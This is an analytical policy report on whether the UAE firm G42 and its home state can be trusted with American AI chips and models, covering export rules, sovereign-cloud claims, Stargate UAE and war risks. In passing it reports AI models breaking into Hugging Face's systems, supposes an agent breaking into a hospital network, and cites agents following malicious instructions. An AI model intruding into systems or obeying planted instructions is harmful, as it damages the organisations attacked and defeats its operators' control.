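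- The Senate's draft of the next defense act would bar the Pentagon from buying or using models associated with ten Chinese developers, including Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", which other developers have made by adapting or imitating the barred ones. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, note.
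- The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would extend a ban to the whole federal government and to software built on the barred models.

CTB with Zhou Zhou expect such rules to have a chilling effect, because a company that sells to both the government and private customers may drop Chinese models altogether. On November 20, the two House committees published their report on Chinese open-weight models, which recommends building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models are already in use. But on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

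G42 is in an odd position because Abu Dhabi's models are neither American nor Chinese, though one of them is built on a Chinese base model. The White House exemption doesn't mention them, since they aren't American.

### What sovereign control means in G42's products

Digital Embassies, G42's offer to other governments, sets the legal terms, and Greenshield, its technical counterpart, puts them into practice.

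The idea is modeled on embassies, which stand on another country's soil but which the host's police can't enter without permission. Estonia applied this to data in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of state records in a data center there under similar protection. G42 compares sovereignty to "a flag that travels with a workload", meaning that a customer's law should follow its data and programs to whichever data center runs them. The attraction is that a country can start using AI now instead of waiting years to build its own data centers.

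Under Digital Embassies, the customer's government and the host's government sign an agreement in advance, and the law of the customer's country then governs the customer's data and systems. A company can't make such an agreement alone. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, spoke in support of the plan in G42's announcement, which suggests how much the product depends on the UAE state. G42 said in the announcement that discussions with partner countries were advancing, but named none that had signed.

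An agreement between the UAE and another government also doesn't bind the United States. Microsoft's cloud supports the plan "where appropriate", and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. If an African health ministry stored patient records in Abu Dhabi on a Microsoft service, American authorities could still demand them under that law, despite the ministry's agreement with the UAE.

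Core42 operates Greenshield, which covers identity, access, data handling and auditing. G42's announcement doesn't specify who keeps the encryption keys, which are needed to read the encrypted data. If the ministry keeps them on its own equipment, Core42 can't read the files it stores. If Core42 keeps them, the ministry has to rely on Core42's promise not to read the files. Even with its own keys, the ministry has to let the data become readable while a model works on it. Some newer chips can shield data from the machine's operator at that stage, but the ministry then has to trust the chip's maker.

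The announcement promises continuity but doesn't address who could shut the service down. Core42 could turn off the machines, the host government could close the building in breach of its agreement, and Microsoft could withdraw any of its own services that the system uses. If the ministry used a closed model, the model's maker could also cut off access to it.

An open-weight model removes that last party from the list but leaves the others. It also lets the ministry move elsewhere if it has kept a copy of the model and its data and can find other machines. A ministry that wants control in the strong sense should therefore ask for the keys, a tested way to move and a notice period, which a service called "sovereign" does not necessarily include.

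### Abu Dhabi's open models

G42 has released open models of its own, mostly with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. G42's subsidiary Inception developed Jais, an Arabic and English model, with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras. MBZUAI and G42 also developed K2 Think, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

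| Model | Released | Parameters | Base model | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | None (trained from scratch) | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais family | August 2024 | 590 million to 70 billion | None for some, Meta's Llama 2 for others | Apache 2.0 |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 8 billion and 70 billion | None (trained from scratch) | Apache 2.0 |
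| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive license, and few licenses are better suited to sovereign control. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, and the developer can't later revoke that permission from a user who keeps to the terms.

A developer who adapts someone else's base model inherits whatever the first developer put into it. MBZUAI published a good deal about how it turned Qwen2.5 into K2 Think, but Alibaba never released Qwen's training data, so nobody outside Alibaba could rebuild K2 Think from scratch. For K2 Think V2, the university switched to a base model it had trained itself and called the result "fully sovereign".

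The Falcon models also come from Abu Dhabi, but not from G42. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute, has released them since 2023. Falcon 40B uses the Apache 2.0 license, while the larger Falcon 180B has its own license, which limits companies' right to sell access to the model as a hosted service. Falcon's record is some evidence of how committed Abu Dhabi is to open models, but not of how committed G42 is.

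G42 therefore has a better claim to support open models than its silence inside the alliance suggests. It is less clear whether its models would help a defender in an emergency. GLM 5.2 has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest of them, and there is no public example of Jais or K2 Think doing the kind of forensic work that Hugging Face needed.

### Can G42 rely on a Chinese model?

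G42 has promised Washington that it will keep its distance from China. But if intruders broke into Core42 and closed models refused to analyze the logs, the best available alternative might be GLM 5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so companies generally need a license to send it controlled American goods or technology.

The listing restricts what others may send to Zhipu but doesn't by itself forbid downloading a model that Zhipu has published. Forkast reports that GLM 5.2 has an MIT license, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, so G42 would owe Zhipu nothing. If G42 ran the model on isolated machines, no data or computing power would go to China either. Buying Chinese network equipment, by contrast, ties the buyer to the supplier for parts and updates.

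The House committees draw the opposite lesson from the comparison with network equipment. They argue that Chinese models are spreading as Huawei's equipment once did, because they are cheap and good enough, and that they will be harder to remove. Developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin, which makes it harder to find than a radio on a tower. There is also some evidence that Chinese models are less secure. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, cites this figure in its assessment of Chinese models. The figure is for DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how GLM 5.2 would behave.

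Using GLM 5.2 in an emergency seems compatible with G42's promise to distance itself from China, because analysts can check the model's findings against the logs and delete the model afterwards. If G42 built a ministry's permanent agents on it, a hidden flaw could do damage for years and removing the model would be expensive, so that use would be hard to defend in Washington.

American companies face less suspicion for doing similar things. Cotton's letter mentions Airbnb's chatbot, which runs on Qwen, and Cursor's coding agent, which uses a Kimi model. The version of GLM 5.2 that Hugging Face ran was a compressed copy published under Nvidia's name, as noze's summary shows. It would be inconsistent to condemn G42 for using a model that Nvidia, its American supplier, distributes, but G42 is the company asking for trust and can't count on being judged by the same standard.

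The Senate's draft could bar the Pentagon from using one of G42's own products, because the 2025 version of K2 Think would apparently count as a derivative of an Alibaba model. K2 Think V2 is built on a model developed in Abu Dhabi, so it looks much less likely to be barred, although the draft also covers models trained on a barred model's outputs.

### Can a customer be sovereign on chips that Washington watches?

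G42 plans to show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. If a foreign government used G42's Digital Embassy service to run its tax system on those chips, the United States might be able to learn that the government was a customer and roughly what it was doing, even though the government had been told it had full control.

Some monitoring is compatible with sovereign control. G42 can report that a tax ministry rents 200 chips without reading citizens' tax returns. If the ministry holds its own encryption keys and G42's reports cover only locations, customers and broad types of use, the ministry's data can stay secret. The ministry still decides which programs to run and which of its officials may use them.

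US export rules, however, limit the ministry's freedom to choose users. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from evading chip controls through remote access to data centers in third countries. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So if the ministry hires a contractor and wants to give it a large share of the computing power, Core42 has to ask who owns the contractor. If the parent company is in China, the ministry's approval can't override the US license requirement.

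G42's promise of "full legal authority and control" isn't justified, because on these terms a customer's sovereign control isn't protected from the United States. It can be protected from G42 if the customer holds the keys, and from the UAE if the agreement holds. G42 could still reasonably defend the product on the grounds that no country has complete control over its technology. A state that builds its own data center will most likely fill it with American chips too, and one that chooses Chinese chips will depend on China instead.

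Some governments will accept this, or even welcome it, because American oversight also makes it harder for Core42 to misuse their systems. Others want sovereignty because they fear that Washington will cut them off, and the June 12 order gave them reason to. An open-weight model would protect them from a repeat of that order, but they would still run it on American chips.

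## G42 as a business partner of US technology companies

American companies have invested in G42, run services in its data centers, sold it chips and built products with it. G42 calls them all partners, but these relationships require different amounts of trust. Nvidia can sell a chip without learning much about how the buyer runs its business. Microsoft owns part of G42, so it loses money if the US government stops trusting G42.

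It helps to separate four roles that G42 can play:

- a recipient of investment, when an American company owns part of it;
- a host, when an American company runs its services in data centers that G42 builds;
- a buyer, when G42 purchases American chips;
- a co-developer, when G42 and an American company make a model or service together.

| Company | What G42 is to it | Main example |
|---|---|---|
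| Microsoft | Recipient of investment, host, co-developer | $1.5 billion stake; cloud services for UAE customers |
| OpenAI | Host, co-developer | Stargate UAE; the ADNOC agreement |
| Nvidia | Buyer | GB300 systems for Stargate UAE |
| Oracle | Host | Will operate Stargate UAE with OpenAI |
| Cisco | Customer for network and security equipment | Stargate UAE |
| Cerebras | Buyer, co-developer | Supercomputers; the Jais language model |

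Money also flows from Abu Dhabi to the American companies. G42 helped found MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. According to CSIS, MGX was one of the first four equity funders of the Stargate Project, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to speak well of its Emirati partners, regardless of its views on their security.

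### The 2024 Microsoft deal

Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, gaining a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers in the region. The deal therefore gave Microsoft a large customer and a local ally for selling cloud services in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

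For example, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest bank, agreed to move its data center to Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also agreed to use the "sovereign controls platform" from G42's subsidiary Core42, which keeps the bank's data compliant with UAE rules. That platform runs on Azure, so the bank depends on both Microsoft and Core42.

The $1.5 billion is about a tenth of what Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE. In a late 2025 post, Microsoft put the total at $15.2 billion from 2023 through 2029, with more than $10 billion of that for data centers and other infrastructure. Microsoft obtained its own US licenses for the chips in its UAE data centers, so those approvals are better evidence that the US government trusts Microsoft than that it trusts G42.

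The most unusual part of the deal is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies, G42 and Microsoft. They wrote it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments to give both governments assurances. Microsoft also consulted Republican and Democratic members and staff in both houses of Congress, and says it changed the text in response.

The agreement is binding, and it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in several areas:

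- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and the transfer of technology;
- data protection and responsible AI;
- "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who a customer really is before a company serves it.

Microsoft's two posts mention a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but they don't specify which standards apply, who audits the companies, what penalty follows a breach or whether either government sees the results. So an outsider can't tell how far up a customer's chain of owners Core42 has to look for a barred company, or what happens to G42 if Core42 doesn't look far enough.

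G42's agreement with Microsoft is better evidence of its trustworthiness than its membership in the Open Secure AI Alliance. The agreement binds G42 and covers export controls and customers, the issues that worry Washington. Microsoft would also lose money and reputation if G42 broke it. But Microsoft profits from the partnership too, so it has a reason to settle a problem quietly.

It is also unclear how much of G42's business the agreement covers. CSIS found in late 2024 that G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its Microsoft agreement outlined, either alone or with other partners. G42's biggest project is to build a cluster for someone else, and Microsoft's posts do not make clear whether the company's assurances cover such clusters.

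### Stargate UAE and the campus

On May 15, 2025, the presidents of the United States and the UAE announced plans for a UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced Stargate UAE, the campus's first big project.

The planned campus would have 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Stargate UAE would use 1 gigawatt of that, and its first stage would provide 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus total. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, estimates that the full gigawatt would power the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full capacity, it could consume as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon,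 2026).

G42 is building Stargate UAE through its subsidiary Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies security and network equipment. The partners' joint announcement, published on SoftBank Group's site, names SoftBank as a partner but does not specify its role. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them.

This arrangement should reassure Washington somewhat because two American companies will run the cluster day to day, even though G42 may own the chips. G42 couldn't easily rent part of the cluster to a barred customer without those companies noticing. Washington has no such check on Core42's own cloud.

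The rest of the campus is also mainly for American companies. Its computing is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that run very large clouds. G42 could sell computing there under its own name only as an approved provider. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that by October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus.

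The UAE is paying for at least part of the Abu Dhabi project and has agreed to invest an equal amount in US AI infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) cites a source who expected G42 to channel $8 billion to $10 billion into each, up to $20 billion in all.

The sum that Axios reported wouldn't pay for the whole of Stargate UAE. The full gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Epoch AI's estimate is closer to $38 billion, with $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts, so the reported sum looks about right for the first stage. It is unclear who would pay for the other 800 megawatts.

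People in the UAE are also supposed to benefit, though reports differ on how. Axios wrote that the deal would secure subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for the entire population. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* is vaguer. It promises only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and give people the ability to use its technology, and it doesn't mention free subscriptions.

### What was running by late 2026

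No one has publicly confirmed that any part of Stargate UAE was running by early December 2026. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and sits on G42's board, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June 2026, the expected date had become "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

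Epoch AI's entry for the cluster, updated on November 18, still listed it as under construction with no power in use, and projected that the first two buildings would be operating by December 1. Both statements are weak evidence of the site's condition, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of it was a year old. Epoch AI's median estimate for the cluster to reach a full gigawatt is January 2028.

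G42 has experience running large computers, though not yet at the scale it has promised OpenAI. In November 2025, it said it had three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, along with a newly announced one in New York that ranked 20th.

A host also has to protect its data centers, and the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made that harder. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target and published what they said was a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

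Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread the campus over several places instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering air defenses and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The sources expected the first stage to go ahead at its current site, with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Both accounts could be true if the changes affect only the later stages.

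The attacks complicate the claim that G42 can keep American technology safe. A missile could disable an American company's computers even if G42 checked its customers flawlessly. Spreading the campus across several sites would make one strike less damaging, but G42 would have more sites to guard and American officials would have more to inspect.

### The ADNOC agreement

G42 is a co-developer under a deal it signed with OpenAI and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, in early November 2026. They signed it on the first day of ADIPEC, an annual energy conference in Abu Dhabi. G42 takes part through Inception42, which will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, according to CNN Business Arabic.

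A model like ChatGPT can answer general questions about pumps but has no information about a particular pump on an ADNOC platform. Software that connects the model to company records could find that pump's maintenance history and sensor readings and pass them to the model with an engineer's question. Whoever builds that software also has to decide which records the model may access and which employees may ask about them. ADNOC would therefore have to trust Inception42 with sensitive information, even though the model is OpenAI's.

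This position is useful to G42 because it earns money without having to build a model as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI gets an important customer, and ADNOC gets a local company to deal with. But the arrangement doesn't give ADNOC the sovereign control that G42 advertises. If ADNOC relies on closed models, OpenAI could withdraw them or the US government could cut off foreign access, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Inception42 could reduce this risk by designing its software so that ADNOC can switch to an open-weight model, but it is not publicly known whether it plans to.

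### Peng Xiao's case for exporting AI

A week before the ADNOC signing, Peng Xiao told the Dubai AI Festival that the UAE had a chance to become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). The idea is that the UAE would use its cheap energy to run AI at home and sell the results abroad over the internet. For example, a bank in Kenya could send its questions to a data center in Abu Dhabi and pay for the answers. The UAE would in effect be exporting its energy in a much more valuable form than gas or oil.

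Xiao said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people, close to OpenAI's estimate that Stargate UAE could serve everyone within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. Both figures are based on where people live, not on how many are expected to become customers. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's announcement of the project names no overseas customers and includes no forecast of export revenue. The UAE government has not set a target for replacing energy exports with AI, so for now that goal is Xiao's ambition and not official policy.

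Abu Dhabi owns its oil and can sell it to almost anyone, but it needs American chips to export AI. Most of the campus is also for American companies, which would sell many of the services and keep much of the revenue. If the Kenyan bank buys from OpenAI, G42 might earn little more than rent. To earn more, G42 would have to sell through Core42 or add something of its own, as Inception42 is doing for ADNOC.

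American officials and companies still have reasons to like the plan. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the company wanted to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails", meaning American AI systems. A Kenyan bank, for example, might use OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi instead of Alibaba's. But somebody has to check every new foreign customer, and the more of them G42 gains, the harder it will be to show that none is fronting for a barred company.

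### How the alliance fits these partnerships

G42's partners Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco are members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, but OpenAI, for which G42 is building its largest project, is not. The alliance's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Xiao's statement on joining praised open models "alongside frontier closed models", which gave G42's partners nothing to object to. He would have been criticizing the product that OpenAI plans to run in Abu Dhabi if he had said that defenders should prefer open models, and praising only closed ones would have made it hard to explain why G42 was joining or why it had released Jais for anyone to download.

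Xiao probably meant what he said, since G42 makes money from data centers whichever kind of model runs in them. Nvidia takes the same position, and Microsoft uses its UAE data centers to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-source developers. But because the position suits every part of G42's business, it is weak evidence of commitment to any part. A public request for OpenAI to take part in SAFE, the proposed incident exchange, would have been stronger evidence.

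If an OpenAI agent running at Stargate UAE broke into a European hospital's network, OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it had joined SAFE. G42 might join as a hosting provider, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and would probably hold most of the records investigators need. G42 could require OpenAI to share those records as a condition of using the site, but its most important project depends on OpenAI as a tenant, and there is no public sign that G42 has tried to set such a condition.

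## The UAE as a security partner of the United States

US officials have judged G42 partly by the conduct of its home country. When BIS let the company buy advanced chips without a license in July 2026, it cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran (O'Kane, 2026, *US eases UAE export controls*). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* quotes the Commerce Department as also citing the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. None of these reasons for trusting the state concerns how well Core42 checks its customers.

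### Where the company and the state separate

In practice, G42 is hard to separate from the UAE government, although as a company it can't sign an international agreement, write export law or run air defenses. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, and as the UAE's national security adviser he endorsed the principles for AI cooperation in the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce has called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion". *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the company as effectively controlled by the UAE.

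US export rules treat the UAE government and G42 separately. O'Kane explains that the July rule lists UAE government agencies apart from G42 and Core42, and that only the two companies lose their license-free access after 270 days unless they become American-owned. If G42 missed that deadline, it would have to apply for licenses again, but a UAE ministry could still import advanced chips for its own use without one.

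The UAE's own case for being trusted mixes evidence about the country with evidence about G42. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents three commitments as reasons for American regulators to be confident: the state's membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains; G42's assurance agreement with Microsoft; and G42's plan for monitoring its chips. The embassy therefore uses the company's promises as evidence about the country, while BIS cited the country's war record as a reason to sell to the company. An observer who counts both the country's record and the company's promises could easily count the same evidence twice.

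The Microsoft agreement is also narrower than the embassy's use of it suggests. Chavez reports that it has enforcement provisions, including financial penalties, arbitration in London and a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet every quarter. But the agreement appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE.

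### What the two governments have agreed

| Agreement | What the UAE promised | What it received | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Defense Partner status, September 2024 | Closer military cooperation | Joint training and exercises, and a status that only India shared | Yes, in a joint statement |
| AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | Matching investment in US data centers, and rules against diversion closer to those of the US | Support for the Abu Dhabi campus and a route to advanced chips | Summaries only |
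| Pax Silica, joined January 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technology | A place in the group, and a general promise of access to technology | Yes |

President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner on September 23, 2024, during the first visit to Washington by a UAE president. The status, described in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), allows closer cooperation between the armed forces. Biden separately affirmed a US commitment to the UAE's territorial defense. The UAE's promises were mostly general. The two presidents wanted to do more to intercept illicit shipments of weapons and technology, the closest the military part of the statement comes to addressing chip diversion.

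The status later helped the UAE get chips anyway. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials approached the White House soon after Operation Epic Fury began and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. The argument has some merit, since a country that trains with American forces already handles sensitive American equipment. But an air force's ability to guard its jets doesn't show that a cloud company in the same country will avoid renting servers to the wrong customer.

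### The May 2025 framework

The two governments signed the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes it in four short paragraphs. The United States would support the Abu Dhabi campus, which would have to meet "robust US security standards". The two governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and would set up a working group within 30 days.

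According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It also committed to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion.

Neither statement gives a number of chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites Reuters' sources, who said that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. According to Chavez, about 100,000 of those would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. Five months after the signing, the two sides still hadn't settled the detailed security conditions or how to enforce them.

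In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favors the Gulf deals, also noted that the Commerce Department had not published the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached to the first large chip approval. The institute urged the department to publish them, mainly to give companies enough certainty to invest. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether G42 had met the requirements, instead of relying on the word of two governments that both want the deal to succeed.

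The working group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, ten months after the agreement. In a State Department release, reprinted in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, American officials called their commitments, including continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", "ironclad". The Emiratis wanted closer alignment with US standards while keeping their "sovereign decision-making". These two Emirati aims will conflict if Washington asks the UAE to drop a Chinese customer that the UAE wants to keep.

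The embassy compares AI with nuclear power, where the UAE has a good record. Under the 2009 "123 Agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel so that it could receive American nuclear technology. Those are the two main ways to make material for a bomb. This record is a fair sign that the UAE can keep a difficult promise. But the nuclear agreement is binding and public, so other countries can see what the UAE gave up. The AI framework would be easier to trust if the governments published it.

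### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. The pledge was more than four times the $330 billion Mubadala then held, according to the Reuters report *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, carried by Fidelity. The White House put the UAE's total foreign direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, though that measure leaves out smaller shareholdings and most loans.

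Matching the Abu Dhabi campus with five gigawatts of American data centers would cost about $150 billion, or roughly a tenth of the pledge, at the $30 billion per gigawatt that Reuters reported for Stargate UAE. The UAE has repeated the pledge's full figure several times since making it, including in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026) and at the working group's meeting during the war.

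The UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States gives some reason to trust it, because a country with hundreds of billions of dollars in American assets has a lot to lose in a quarrel with Washington. But the money also gives the UAE influence over the officials who are supposed to enforce the rules. An administration that has advertised the investment may be reluctant to announce that some chips are missing.

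### Pax Silica

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The UAE joined on January 14, 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August.

In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the signatories recognize the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control" and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration includes no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and doesn't define a trusted partner. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish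 think tank, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

The group has fewer than 35 members, although Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives that figure. According to ITIF, 35 is the number of countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunities in June. The UAE signed both. G42 and Core42 were in the UAE's official delegation to the June summit, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Middle East AI News also reports that the UAE proposed a group-wide system to verify where American chips are and who uses them. The proposal closely resembles G42's own monitoring plan, so the state seems to be promoting the company's idea to other governments.

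In November 2026, the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including the United States, Japan, India, Israel and the UK. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavor, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (*U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, Radar Digital, 2026).

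Signing on to Pax Silica, like joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, is mostly a show of goodwill, but Pax Silica's members are governments and can turn its declaration into law. If the November working groups produce common rules on who may rent advanced chips, the UAE could enforce them against Core42, which the alliance cannot do.

### The UAE's own controls

The UAE has its own law on sensitive exports, Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, which the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation administers. Companies need a permit to export or re-export goods on its control list. The law could stop a Dubai trading firm from reshipping servers to a barred buyer if the list covers those servers, but it is poorly suited to preventing remote diversion.

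The May 2025 promise to align regulations could close such gaps, but the work was unfinished a year later. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that after the March 2026 meeting, the two sides still planned to "deepen technical exchanges" on implementing export controls and investment screening.

The UAE Cybersecurity Council, which the cabinet created in 2020, is responsible for national cyber policy and works closely with companies. In 2025 it joined Amazon's cloud business and e&, an Emirati telecoms group, in a program to speed up the use of public cloud services. The White House listed the program among the deals from Trump's visit. The council has also published reports on the country's cyber threats with CPX, G42's security company.

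The council's partnership with CPX gives it access to the company's expertise. The partnership would become awkward if the council had to investigate an intrusion at Core42, because CPX is a sister company of Core42. American officials would find a report from an investigator outside the G42 group more convincing.

### Data centers in the war with Iran

The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain took the servers in both countries offline from early March until at least July, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on the US national security law website Just Security. Iranian missiles hit the Bahrain centers again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Satellite images suggested that construction of Stargate UAE was continuing despite Iran's threats against the site.

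An attacker can also stop a data center by cutting off its power. In May a drone hit an electricity generator at the Barakah nuclear plant, outside its inner perimeter. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the drone came from Iraqi territory. Nuclear power is part of the planned supply for the Abu Dhabi campus.

The war has also weakened the economic case for building in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months on average, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. Just Security assumed that the war would add a six-month delay, raise construction costs by 10% for everything except the computers, and require yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. On those assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

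Skilled workers may be harder to find too. According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. Foreign specialists can leave a country at war more easily than locals can.

### Whether the war made the UAE more trustworthy

One argument for trusting the UAE with US AI technology is that it backed an American campaign while Iran was firing missiles at its territory, which shows more commitment than signing a declaration. The working group met during the fighting, and both governments presented this as a sign of how much the partnership mattered to them. A country under attack also needs American weapons and air defenses, which gives it a strong reason not to anger Washington by letting chips leak.

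This argument's weakness is that chip controls are mainly about China. The UAE had its own reasons to oppose Iran, and doing so didn't require it to give up business with Chinese companies. Just Security found that the UAE had made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but hadn't necessarily "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure".

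The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the country has chosen American technology: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that G42 helped found, has invested in a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral. Just Security reads the investment as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside both the American and Chinese systems. The investment poses little security threat, but it suggests that the ambassador's claim is too strong.

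The war is good evidence that the UAE will stand with the United States against Iran, but only weak evidence of what it would do if a valuable Chinese customer wanted computing power. The war also doesn't rule out the UAE being a worse place to put the chips. Microsoft could trust its Emirati partners completely and still prefer to build its next data center in Texas.

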